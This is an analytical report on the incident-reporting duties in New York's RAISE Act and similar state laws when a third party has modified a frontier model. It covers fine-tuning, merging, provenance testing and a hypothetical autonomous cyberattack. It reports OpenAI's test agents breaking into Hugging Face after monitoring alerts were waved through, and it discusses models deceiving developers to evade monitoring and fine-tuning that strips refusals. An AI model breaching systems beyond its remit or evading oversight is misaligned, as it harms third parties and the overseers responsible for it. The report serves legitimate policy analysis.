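# Incident reports and liability when a third party has modified a frontier AI model

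## The New York memorandum and the problem it addresses

Several US states and the European Union have passed laws requiring companies that train the most capable AI models to report serious incidents involving those models to governments. This duty is harder to fulfil when someone else has altered the model, because the company that trained it may not know who changed it, what they changed, or even that an altered copy exists. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York touched on this problem in one sentence of the memorandum she issued on 19 December 2025, when she signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act).

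She wrote that if an "unaffiliated third party" has modified a frontier model, the developer's incident report, "if any", "may describe" the limits of what the developer knows "with respect to that incident", and she added the qualification "as appropriate". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reprinted the passage in *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under the Act as it now stands, a frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (FLOP, or floating-point operations), and a frontier developer is a company that has trained one or begun to.

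### Four qualifications

The words "if any" in Hochul's sentence leave open whether the developer has to report at all. The sentence therefore does not establish that a third party's modification excuses the developer from reporting, or that every incident involving a modified copy requires a report. The answer depends on the Act's definition of a critical safety incident, the event that triggers the duty to report.

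"May" makes the description of limits optional, so a developer that files a bare report without stating what it does not know still complies with the memorandum. This is a little odd from the state's point of view, because if a report does not identify who modified the model, an official would want to know whether the developer looked and found nothing or never looked.

The words "with respect to that incident" limit the permission to a particular event. It would not cover a stock paragraph in every report about how nobody can keep track of published models, or vagueness about the original model, which the developer built and tested itself.

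"As appropriate" is the vaguest of the four, and Hochul gave no test for it. The most natural reading is that the limits a developer claims must match the limits it really faces. A customer who modifies a model through the developer's own paid service is an unaffiliated third party, but the developer probably holds the altered model and the data that went into it, so it has little basis for claiming ignorance. If a stranger downloads the model and alters it on private machines, the developer may have neither the altered model nor the data. Hochul's sentence covers both situations, and only the words "as appropriate" distinguish them.

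### Why the sentence is not law

New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then change it through a second bill, known as a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes chapter amendments as one of the governor's tools for negotiation. New York enacted the RAISE Act this way. Legislators passed the original bill in June 2025. Governor Hochul then proposed replacing its whole text with the language of California's law, SB 53, according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an...* She signed the bill in December based on an agreement with the legislature. The amending bill, S8828, followed on 6 January 2026, passed its second chamber on 11 March and was signed by Hochul on 27 March, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

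S8828 repealed the article that Hochul had signed in December and replaced it with a new Article 44-B of the General Business Law. In the memorandum, the sentence on modified models comes between promises of a seventy-two-hour deadline for reports and a new state office to receive them. The New York State Senate's printed text of S8828 includes the deadline and the office but not the sentence on modified models, and the word "unaffiliated" does not appear in the bill.

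The legislature has not since added a provision on models that third parties have modified. The consolidated text of the reporting section, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), dates from 3 April 2026 and does not mention them. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), checked on 10 November, gives the same date for the last change to a neighbouring section. The extracts in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), published on 12 November, match the April wording. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. More amendments may follow, as Wilson (2026), in *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State*, reported that Hochul plans to return to the subject in her next annual address.

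New York judges start from the words of a statute and turn to the history of its passage mainly when the words leave room for doubt. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* calls Hochul's document an approval memorandum. Such memoranda are part of that history, so the sentence in hers can persuade a judge but cannot bind one. Her memorandum is unusual because the text she was signing has since been replaced. However, it records the agreement that S8828 carried out, and she was a party to that agreement. Since the Act is not yet in force, no court has had to judge an incident report under it.

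The permission's absence from S8828 seems to be weak evidence that the legislature considered and rejected it. The bill requires a report to include a date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Nothing in these requirements stops a developer from adding what it does not know, and it may file an amended report when it learns more. The drafters could easily have thought an express permission unnecessary.

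Neither document protects a developer whose early report turns out to be wrong. Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) calls this a no-win situation, because a company may be accused of inaccuracy if it files quickly and may miss the deadline if it waits for a clear picture. The law firm adds that Hochul's sentence does not solve the timing problem. The firm seems right about lateness but may be too pessimistic about error. The Act's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows, and the ban is not limited to published documents. A developer could therefore try to invoke the exemption for a mistaken incident report, at least if the mistake concerned catastrophic risk.

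The new office's staff have more reason than a judge to follow the governor's memorandum, because the office sits inside the Department of Financial Services, whose head the governor appoints. The office can also make rules about reporting, so it could write the permission into a regulation or add a box for it to the form. But a box on the form would not bind the attorney general, who is elected separately and brings the enforcement cases. She announced her own AI unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

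### Ways of changing a model

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A large model has many billions of them. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. For most practical purposes, the resulting file of weights is the model. If a company publishes that file, the model is called open-weight, and anyone can download it and then run, copy or alter it without contacting the company again.

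The most common modification is fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples. It usually costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop it from refusing dangerous requests.

Merging combines the weights of two models, number by number, without any training. The two models have the same internal layout and are often fine-tuned versions of one original. In the simplest form, each new weight is λw₁ + (1 − λ)w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the corresponding weights in the two models and λ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Merging takes very little computing power, and the resulting model can combine the work of several people who have never met.

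Distillation goes further from the original. A developer uses a large model, or just its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities, as A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. The smaller model need not contain any of the larger one's weights, and its developer may never have had access to them. (If the developer starts from an existing model instead of from scratch, the product is a modified copy of one model and an imitation of another.)

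Finally, people can change what a model does without changing its weights. They can write standing instructions for it, connect it to a web browser or a command line, or run it in a loop in which each output leads to the next action. A model that uses tools to work through a long task in such a loop is called an agent.

Hochul did not say which of these she meant by "modified", but the Act gives some help. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) counts computing used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" towards the frontier threshold (reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward). Fine-tuning is therefore a modification, and merging presumably is too. The definition of "deploy" lists "modification" and "combination with other software" separately, which suggests that adding tools is not a modification. An early New York State Senate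 print of the original bill also lists them separately, and adds an item for using a model to "create another foundation model", which is closer to distillation. The original bill also covered some distilled models, but Hochul's rewrite dropped those provisions, as Lapowsky reported, and S8828 does not contain them.

On this reading, a modified model is one whose weights somebody has changed, so Hochul's sentence does not cover a distilled model or an agent built on unchanged weights. This distinction is clear in law but rather arbitrary in practice, because a developer may know as little about a third party's agent as about a third party's fine-tuning.

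### Who counts as unaffiliated

The Act does not define "unaffiliated", but it defines an "affiliate" as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. A parent company, a subsidiary and a sister company under the same parent are all affiliates. The legislature used the term for a different purpose, adding up a corporate group's revenues to determine whether a developer counts as large, so applying it to Hochul's sentence is an inference, though an obvious one.

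The legislature also left "control" undefined. US securities rules use nearly the same wording and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. If New York officials adopted that definition, an ordinary customer and someone who stole the weights would both be unaffiliated. An investor with a large minority stake and a board seat would be harder to classify.

### Reporting an incident and paying for it

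A duty to report is owed to the state. The legislature explained in its findings for S8828 that authorities should be "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nuclear power, aviation and healthcare, where incident reporting is used for learning as well as accountability. For these purposes it hardly matters whether the company filing the report did anything wrong, since investigators can learn from an accident that was nobody's fault.

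To win compensation, people who suffer harm ordinarily have to prove that the defendant was careless or supplied a defective product, and that this caused their loss. The Act gives them no new right to sue and leaves their rights under other laws unchanged. A developer may therefore have to report an incident for which it owes no compensation, and filing the report does not settle whether it is liable.

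A large developer that fails to report risks a penalty of at most $1 million the first time, while a lawsuit over a major cyberattack could cost it a thousand times that. This difference affects how companies will write their reports, because the lawyer who reviews a report will have the lawsuit in mind. A statement of limits, in which the developer sets out what it does not know, why, and what it did to find out, is useful to the state, but it is also a convenient place for the developer to start building a defence.

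### The case of A and B

The rest of this report uses a hypothetical case. Developer A trains a general-purpose model with 2×10^26 FLOP and publishes its weights. Firm B, which has no corporate tie to A, downloads the weights and fine-tunes the model with 4×10^24 FLOP. An unidentified customer of B runs the modified model as an unsupervised agent. The agent carries out a cyberattack that causes $1.2 billion in damage. Developer A learns of the attack from the press.

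A's training run was twice the Act's threshold. B's was 2% of A's, or 4% of the threshold, so that computing alone could not have produced a frontier model. Whether B is still a frontier developer depends on whether A's operations count toward B's total. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) excludes from the definition companies that merely use, host or build applications on other developers' models. That exclusion seems to cover B's customer, but it fits B less well because B changed the weights.

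When the story breaks, A has the newspaper article and its records of how it trained and tested the original model. It does not have B's training data or the customer's logs, and it may never have heard of B. The article could be wrong about which model the attacker used. Even if the article is right, A cannot tell from it whether the agent's skill at breaking into computers was already in the weights A published or came from B's fine-tuning.

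## What a developer can find out about a modified copy of its model

Developer A's chances of learning what happened depend mostly on how B got the model. B could have fine-tuned it on A's servers, or at a cloud host with a licence from A. B could also have downloaded published weights, as in the hypothetical case, or used stolen ones.

### Four routes to a modified model

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer runs the training, and the customer uses the modified model over the internet without ever receiving its weights. The developer therefore has the training data, the modified weights and a log of what the customer did, for as long as it chooses to keep them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer can do while a model stays on its servers: check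 who its customers are, monitor for misuse, enforce its rules, and patch or withdraw the model. The developer may still miss something at the time, and several of the studies the paper cites drew harmful behaviour out of models through this kind of service. But the developer can investigate afterwards using the records it has kept.

A developer can also license its model to a cloud host, which lets its own customers fine-tune and run it. The host has the account details, the modified weights and the logs. The developer sees whatever its contract allows, which could be a list of customers or just a monthly total. After an incident, the developer has to ask the host for any further information, and the host may owe its customer confidentiality.

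A developer that publishes its model's weights loses even this indirect view. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, concluded in its report on open weights that such developers give up the ability to control or see what users do. A developer can take the file down from a public site, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had more than three million downloads a month from one site, according to Casper and colleagues, but OpenAI can't identify the users from that count. NTIA notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, so some company probably has a billing record for the machines that ran B's agent, even though A does not.

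A developer probably knows roughly as little about what happens to a stolen model as it does about a published one. It may be able to tell from its security logs when a copy was taken and which version it was, but not what the thief did next. The thief also has strong reason to hide where the model came from. But because the developer never released the weights, if it can show that someone else's model contains them, it has also shown that they were stolen or leaked.

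| Route | What the developer can see | What it can stop | What it can recover after an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the developer's servers | Customer's account, training data, modified weights, usage logs | The training job, the customer's access, the modified model | All of these, if it kept them |
| Fine-tuning at a licensed host | Whatever the contract provides | Often nothing directly, but it can press the host to act | The host's records, if the host agrees or a court orders it |
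| Downloaded weights | Download counts, and contact details if it asked for them | New downloads from its own page | Its own original, and anything the modifier or a host will share |
| Stolen weights | Perhaps traces of the theft | Nothing, once the copy has left | Its own original and its security logs |

### How many modified models exist, and who records their ancestry

If B published its modified model, A might find it by searching a public site for models that name A's as their parent. The obvious site is Hugging Face, the largest public store of models, where uploaders can tag the base model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) covers all 1,922,385 models on the site in August 2025. It reports a base-model tag on 29.6% of them, or about 570,000, and a named training dataset on 7.1%. An earlier paper, *We Should Chart an Atlas of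 All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), put the share that names a parent at under 30%, when the site was gaining over 100,000 models a month.

Some of the other 70% are original models with no parent to name, so a missing tag does not prove concealment. The counts also cover models of every size and kind, including small image classifiers, so they describe record-keeping in general rather than the habits of companies that modify frontier models. Uploaders fill in the tags themselves, and none of these studies gives a rate for false tags.

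Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used the tags to draw family trees for 1.86 million models. Looking only for direct descendants can miss most derivatives. In the tree for one IBM model, only 18 of the 146 derivatives were made directly from that model, and the other 128 all descend from two of those 18. Some branches elsewhere on the site run to nearly 40 generations. Derivatives also tend to have less documentation. A parent's model card (the page that describes a model) is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated.

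The two groups disagree about how many models have a card. Laufer and colleagues retrieved cards for 67% of models, while Horwitz and colleagues put the share without one at over 60% in one place and over 50% in another. The 67% figure seems more reliable, since Laufer and colleagues downloaded the cards and counted 1,247,149 of them. But a card may be only a few characters long. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of reuse were empty.

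Models that have been modified repeatedly account for a smaller share of downloads than of available models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of downloads to models modified two or more times. This is only mildly reassuring for an investigator, because a single obscure copy can cause an incident.

People who work with these models don't usually trace them far either. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who build software with them for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026). Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users traced a model's ancestry past its immediate parent, and 40.0% of publishers and 45.3% of users named undocumented base models as an obstacle. Roughly one in fourteen invited publishers and one in nineteen invited users replied, and those who did may care more about documentation than the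 rest.

For recruitment, they started with 90,351 accounts that had contributed language models to Hugging Face, and found public email addresses through linked profiles for only 5,981 (6.6%). So even when A finds the right model page, it often won't find the person behind it without the host's help.

Many modified models never reach such a site. For *Policy or Community?* (2026), Kang, Lin and Hwang interviewed 19 people who make modified image models. Twelve of them shared models in private groups on the chat service Discord, and six of those shared them nowhere else. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited partly through Discord, which would raise the number. But Horwitz and colleagues point out that companies and laboratories also keep many models to themselves, and a company like B might offer its modified model to paying customers without publishing the file.

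### How a provenance test works

When the records fail, A can test whether a suspect model descends from its own. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, start from the observation that a modified model usually goes on answering much as its parent did. Their method needs only the ability to send the suspect model questions, not a copy of its weights. In outline, a test of this kind goes as follows:

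1. A picks the original it suspects and a control group of models that are unrelated to it.
2. It sends the same prompts to the suspect, the original and every control.
3. For each comparison it works out an agreement rate, a = k/n, where n is the number of prompts and k is the number on which the two models gave the same output.
4. It checks whether the suspect agrees with the original more than with the controls, by a margin too large to put down to luck. Because it makes many comparisons, and any one of them could mislead by chance, it demands stronger evidence from each.

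Suppose that A uses 1,000 prompts, and the suspect's next word matches the original's 640 times and the closest control's 450 times. If we treat the two match rates as independent, the standard error of their difference is √(0.64 × 0.36/1000 + 0.45 × 0.55/1000), or about 0.022. The gap of 0.19 is almost nine standard errors, so luck is not a plausible explanation. A needs the controls because any two competent models will agree on many easy prompts, so 640 matches would mean little without a comparison.

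Nikolić and colleagues tried their test on more than 600 models. Of the models it flagged, 5–10% were not derived from the candidate (90–95% precision), and it missed 10–20% of true descendants (80–90% recall).

Such a test is good for checking a model that A already suspects, but poor for finding descendants among many public models. A test might catch 85% of real descendants and wrongly flag 5% of unrelated models. If A already thinks there is an even chance that B's model descends from its own, a positive result raises that to about 94%. If A instead tests 100,000 public models, of which 500 are its descendants, the test would flag about 425 descendants and 4,975 unrelated models, so fewer than one in twelve flagged models would be a descendant.

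The largest model in the trial had 4 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion. The method doesn't obviously depend on model size, but error rates from small models are weak evidence about large ones.

A can't test a model that its operator has switched off or keeps on a private machine, because A can't send it prompts. Heavy further training can also defeat a test by weakening the resemblance it relies on. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier tests for naming only one ancestor, when a model may have several through merging or a chain of fine-tunes. Its own test returns a set of models built to include all the true relatives with a chosen level of confidence.

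A test based only on outputs could also mistake a distilled model, which Hochul's sentence probably does not cover, for a modified copy. Access to the suspect model's weights would help, because A could compare them with its own number by number. Even then, Horwitz and colleagues explain that someone can reorder a network's internal units, which changes the file but not the behaviour. They think current methods for learning from weights cannot handle the scale of real model collections.

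Reconstructing a whole family tree of models is harder than testing one pair. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), one of the newest attempts, evaluates its method on five trees of seven to nine models each, none more than three generations deep. Investigators can't yet rely on such methods to tell whether B started from A's original model or from someone else's fine-tune of it.

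### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The best-known recent discovery of an undisclosed base model seems not to have required a statistical test. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, a developer who goes by Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's network traffic through a program on his own computer and reading the model's identifier, which included the string "kimi-k2p5-rl". Cursor confirmed the connection the same day.

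The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Kimi employees who examined the model. VentureBeat's account is better supported because it gives the identifier in full, and a customer's post on Cursor's forum, *Share your experience with Composer 2!* (2026), also points to the model name and links to Fynn's message. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot's staff examined the model after Fynn's post.

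It is less clear what Moonshot knew beforehand. After the story broke, it said publicly that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a host, so this was the licensed-host route and not theft. But a developer can have a valid contract with a host and still not know which products use its model. If The Decoder is right that Kimi employees had to investigate, at least some people at Moonshot did not know.

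Cursor's share of the computing behind Composer 2 is also a little uncertain. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that about a quarter of the computing came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. The Decoder reports his figure as a quarter of the pretraining alone. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes two phases of further training, one on a large body of code and one by reinforcement learning. If Robinson's figure is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing as Moonshot had used for the base. Composer 2.5 followed in May on the same base, and *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share of its computing at 85%, nearly six times Moonshot's. Firm B's share in the hypothetical case is about 2%, and the difference will matter for the EU's compute test.

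A clause in Kimi's licence could have made it public from the start that Cursor's model was built on Kimi. As quoted in the forum post, the clause requires a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met the licence's attribution terms at first, though its arrangement with Fireworks may have had separate terms. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to name the base model "a miss" and promised to name it next time.

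The clue was slight, which is discouraging for A. Cursor's previous model had blocked this kind of interception, and the company soon blocked it in the new one too. A modifier with something to hide could have renamed the model.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

A developer can also fail to recognise a model that never left its own servers. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had been responsible for a break-in at Hugging Face during an internal test. No outsider had modified the models, and OpenAI ran the test, had the logs and employed the people responsible for monitoring it.

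*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's later report. The intrusion peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July, a week after the peak ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the intruders.

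Other accounts differ on the details. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* dates the customer inquiry to 16 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI made the connection after Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July, and that the two companies first communicated on 20 July. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained inaccuracies but did not list them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, counts the days until OpenAI confirmed its role. OpenAI's own dates are probably the best available, because they come from its internal records and make it look unaware for longer. They are not entirely against its interest, however, because a later discovery date also shortens the gap between discovery and disclosure.

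Hugging Face could not have identified the model alone. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and still did not know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its chief executive later said that the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI lab. OpenAI had the evidence Hugging Face lacked. During its own investigation, it found exposed Hugging Face credentials and asked for help cancelling them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and according to Willison, that was when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were one. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) also dates the realisation to this exchange.

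Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. Another team had noticed related behaviour a month earlier. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Once OpenAI knew where to look, it could recover a lot, including about 1,300 agent transcripts that it gave to outside investigators. Developer A would have nothing similar to recover.

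### What a developer cannot know and what it chose not to record

A cannot see the data that B used on B's own machines, or the instructions that B's customer gave the agent. A caused this by publishing the weights, but it would be strange to hold that against A in every case, because the lack of oversight is much of what makes open weights useful. NTIA points out that a hospital or bank can run an open-weight model without sending confidential records to the developer. Casper and colleagues add that open weights keep power over advanced models from concentrating in a few companies and let independent researchers study those models. If A had built in a reporting mechanism, it would have lost those benefits, and a user who controls the software could probably have removed the mechanism.

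Other gaps in A's knowledge come from smaller decisions. Hugging Face lets publishers ask for contact details before a download, but a developer may have decent reasons not to ask. The list would be a record of everyone interested in a sensitive technology, honest researchers might stay away, and the people the developer most needs to identify could give false names or get the file from a friend. A developer could also require a licensed host to pass on its customers' names, but those customers may be the developer's competitors and may not want the developer to know their plans.

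On its own servers, the developer mostly has to choose how long to keep data. Customers who upload medical notes or company secrets have good reason to want them deleted quickly, and a thief could steal any logs the developer keeps. A short retention period can therefore be reasonable, even if it leaves the developer without the records to investigate an incident. Deleting logs is still a choice, and a developer that deleted them after 30 days is in a different position from one that never had any. OpenAI's position in June was different again, because it had the alert and its staff had looked at it.

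A can keep an exact copy of every version it has released, the results of its safety tests, and each version's outputs on a fixed set of prompts without storing anything about its users, so protecting their privacy is no reason to keep poor records of the original model. If A has lost the version that B downloaded, it can't run a provenance test against that version until it finds a copy elsewhere.

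## Deciding whether a report is due in New York, California and Illinois

Developer A has to decide whether to report the attack well before it can finish investigating, and it may have to decide separately for three states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The later two laws copy most of California's wording. New York and California define catastrophic risk identically, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and Illinois uses the same definition. Developer A can therefore use one analysis for most of the decision, but the laws differ in a few ways that affect firm B and the deadlines.

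In each state, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident that pertains to one of its frontier models. All three terms are harder to apply when a third party has modified the model.

### Whether B is a frontier developer

A is clearly a frontier developer, since its own training run passed the threshold. B is harder to classify. Under the laws, a model's training compute includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so the modified model's total is 2.04×10^26 FLOP and it is probably a frontier model itself.

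B may still not be a frontier developer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing on it to meet the threshold. California's definition, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has the same words. B's own computing was only 4% of the threshold.

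B probably owes no report in New York or California, although there is an argument that it does. The Act's definition of a frontier developer refers back to the way the Act measures a frontier model, and that measure includes the original training run without specifying who carried it out. On this reading, B inherits A's total and is over the threshold. But so is anyone who fine-tunes A's model, even with very little computing, and that person would have to publish a transparency report and watch for critical safety incidents. This reading also makes the words "the person has used" redundant. The rule about adding up computing is more naturally read as a way to stop a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting its own training into stages.

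B's position is weaker in Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model. It omits the words about what the person has used. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, so B arguably trained a frontier model, and the computing power that counts could be the model's total instead of B's share. The drafters were more likely shortening a clumsy sentence than extending the law to hobbyists who fine-tune models, but a judge might apply the text as written.

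Under the narrow reading, a frontier model can have no frontier developer, so nobody has to report incidents involving it. For example, if one company trains a model with 8×10^25 FLOP and another adds 4×10^25, the model is over the 10^26 FLOP threshold, but neither company has used that much on it. A company that modifies a model heavily can still qualify as a frontier developer by itself. Cursor reportedly supplied 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5. At that ratio, a modifier passes the threshold alone if the original model took more than about 1.8×10^25 FLOP.

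### Whether the modified model is still one of A's

In all three states, a developer's duty to report extends to incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". A could argue that the model in the attack was B's, because B made it and offered it to customers, and A has never seen it. The measure of a frontier model counts modifications that "the developer applies", which suggests that each developer is responsible for its own changes. The laws also require a new transparency report when a frontier developer releases a substantially modified version of an existing model, so the drafters apparently thought that a modified version could be a separate model. And if A's duty covers the weights no matter who holds them, it also covers copies of copies indefinitely.

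The argument for including the modified model starts from the phrase "pertaining to", which is broader than "caused by" or "carried out by". The laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify, so publishing weights is deployment, and the drafters expected other people to change what a developer deploys. The laws also define catastrophic risk partly by what a developer's deployment contributes to. On this view, an incident can pertain to A's original model if publishing that model contributed to the incident, so it hardly matters who owns the modified model. In her non-binding memorandum, Governor Hochul also assumes that developers may file reports about models that third parties have modified.

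The second argument seems stronger in A's case, where B added only 2% to the computing. It would be weaker for a model like Composer 2.5, where the original model accounts for a small part of the total computing. None of the laws gives a percentage at which a model stops being the original developer's. A would be unwise to skip a report based on the word "its" alone, because missing a required report could lead to a penalty, while filing an unnecessary one would do A very little harm.

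### Three kinds of incident that do not fit

The three states again use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four parts. One part covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their unauthorised modification or removal, if death or bodily injury results. Nobody was hurt in the attack, so this part does not apply.

It would probably fail even if someone had been hurt. A published the weights under a licence that allows people to alter them, and it is hard to call a change unauthorised when the owner permitted it in advance. A would have a better argument that the change was unauthorised if the licence prohibited training the model to break into computers and B did so anyway. A general ban on criminal use wouldn't help much, because it was B's customer who broke it, and the customer changed no weights. If someone steals the weights, they have no permission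 to alter them, so if an altered stolen copy injures someone, A probably has to report it even if A knows nothing about the alteration.

Another part covers loss of control of a frontier model, which also requires death or bodily injury. The laws don't define loss of control or specify whose control they mean. If the agent was doing what B's customer wanted, nobody had lost control of it, except in the sense that A gave up control when it published the weights. That can't be the intended meaning, because it would make every open-weight model out of control from release.

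The part on deception requires no injury or damage. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its frontier developer to get around that developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A has no controls or monitoring on a copy that runs on someone else's machines, so the model has nothing to get around. If B isn't a frontier developer, deceiving B doesn't count either. This part could produce early warnings about models that developers run themselves, but few, if any, about downloaded ones.

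### The catastrophic-risk test

The remaining part covers harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In that incident, a frontier model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

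The $1.2 billion in damage looks sufficient, but A needs to know what that includes, because New York and Illinois do not count a fall in the value of shares. If $250 million of it is a drop in the victims' market value, only $950 million is left and the event isn't reportable. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data should count. Lost sales and the cost of hiring investigators are more doubtful, and a newspaper is unlikely to list them separately.

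A also needs to know whether anyone was supervising the agent, because this branch of the definition covers only conduct with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the hypothetical case, nobody was. If B's customer had picked the targets and approved each step, a cyberattack of the same size would fall outside this branch, which is strange from a victim's point of view because the harm is the same. A may also struggle to find out how closely anyone watched the agent, since the only person who knows may be an unidentified customer of another company.

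The laws don't specify who must have been able to foresee the risk, or when. The most natural reading is that a reasonable developer must have been able to foresee it at the time of release. A published its weights for others to modify, so it can't easily argue that B's fine-tuning was unforeseeable. A's safety tests may show whether it knew that the original model had some skill at breaking into computers. A developer that released a capable model after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen an autonomous cyberattack.

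The requirement fits badly with the purpose of reporting. The New York legislature wrote in its findings for the Act that reports help the government watch for advanced capabilities that may emerge and threaten the public. But if a model caused a disaster that no reasonable developer could have foreseen, the disaster would apparently not qualify under this part of the definition, even though officials could learn more from it than from an expected one.

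The material contribution test applies to what A did, which was to train and publish the model. A's training accounts for about 98% of the computing, but that alone doesn't prove A's contribution was material, because a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a particular skill. If A's original model could have carried out the attack without B's changes, A's contribution was clearly material. If B supplied nearly all of the relevant skill, A has a reasonable argument that it wasn't. Testing this properly is likely to take weeks, so A will have to decide whether to report before it has the results.

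All three laws exclude harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software", but only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This exclusion seems to add little to the main test. B's customer ran the model in a loop with a command line and perhaps some standard hacking tools. If the model chose the targets and planned the break-ins, it materially contributed, and the exclusion doesn't apply. The exclusion would apply if the customer had used an existing computer worm and had the model write only the ransom note. It doesn't cover B's fine-tuning, because changing a model's weights isn't combining the model with other software.

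If the newspaper is right about the model, the damage and the lack of supervision, the event probably qualifies and A should report it. A's contribution is the most doubtful element, and A can explain those doubts in the report.

### The same attack with $300 million in damage

With $300 million in damage and no injuries, no report is due in any of the three states. The damage is below the $1 billion property threshold, and the attack doesn't meet the other three parts of the definition for the reasons already given.

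A risk of losing more than a billion dollars has not really materialised if the feared attack causes a loss of $300 million. One could argue that the risk materialises whenever the attack takes place, even if the loss is smaller, and the text just about allows this reading because it refers to "harm" without repeating the threshold. But a state that wanted reports of near misses would presumably have asked for them.

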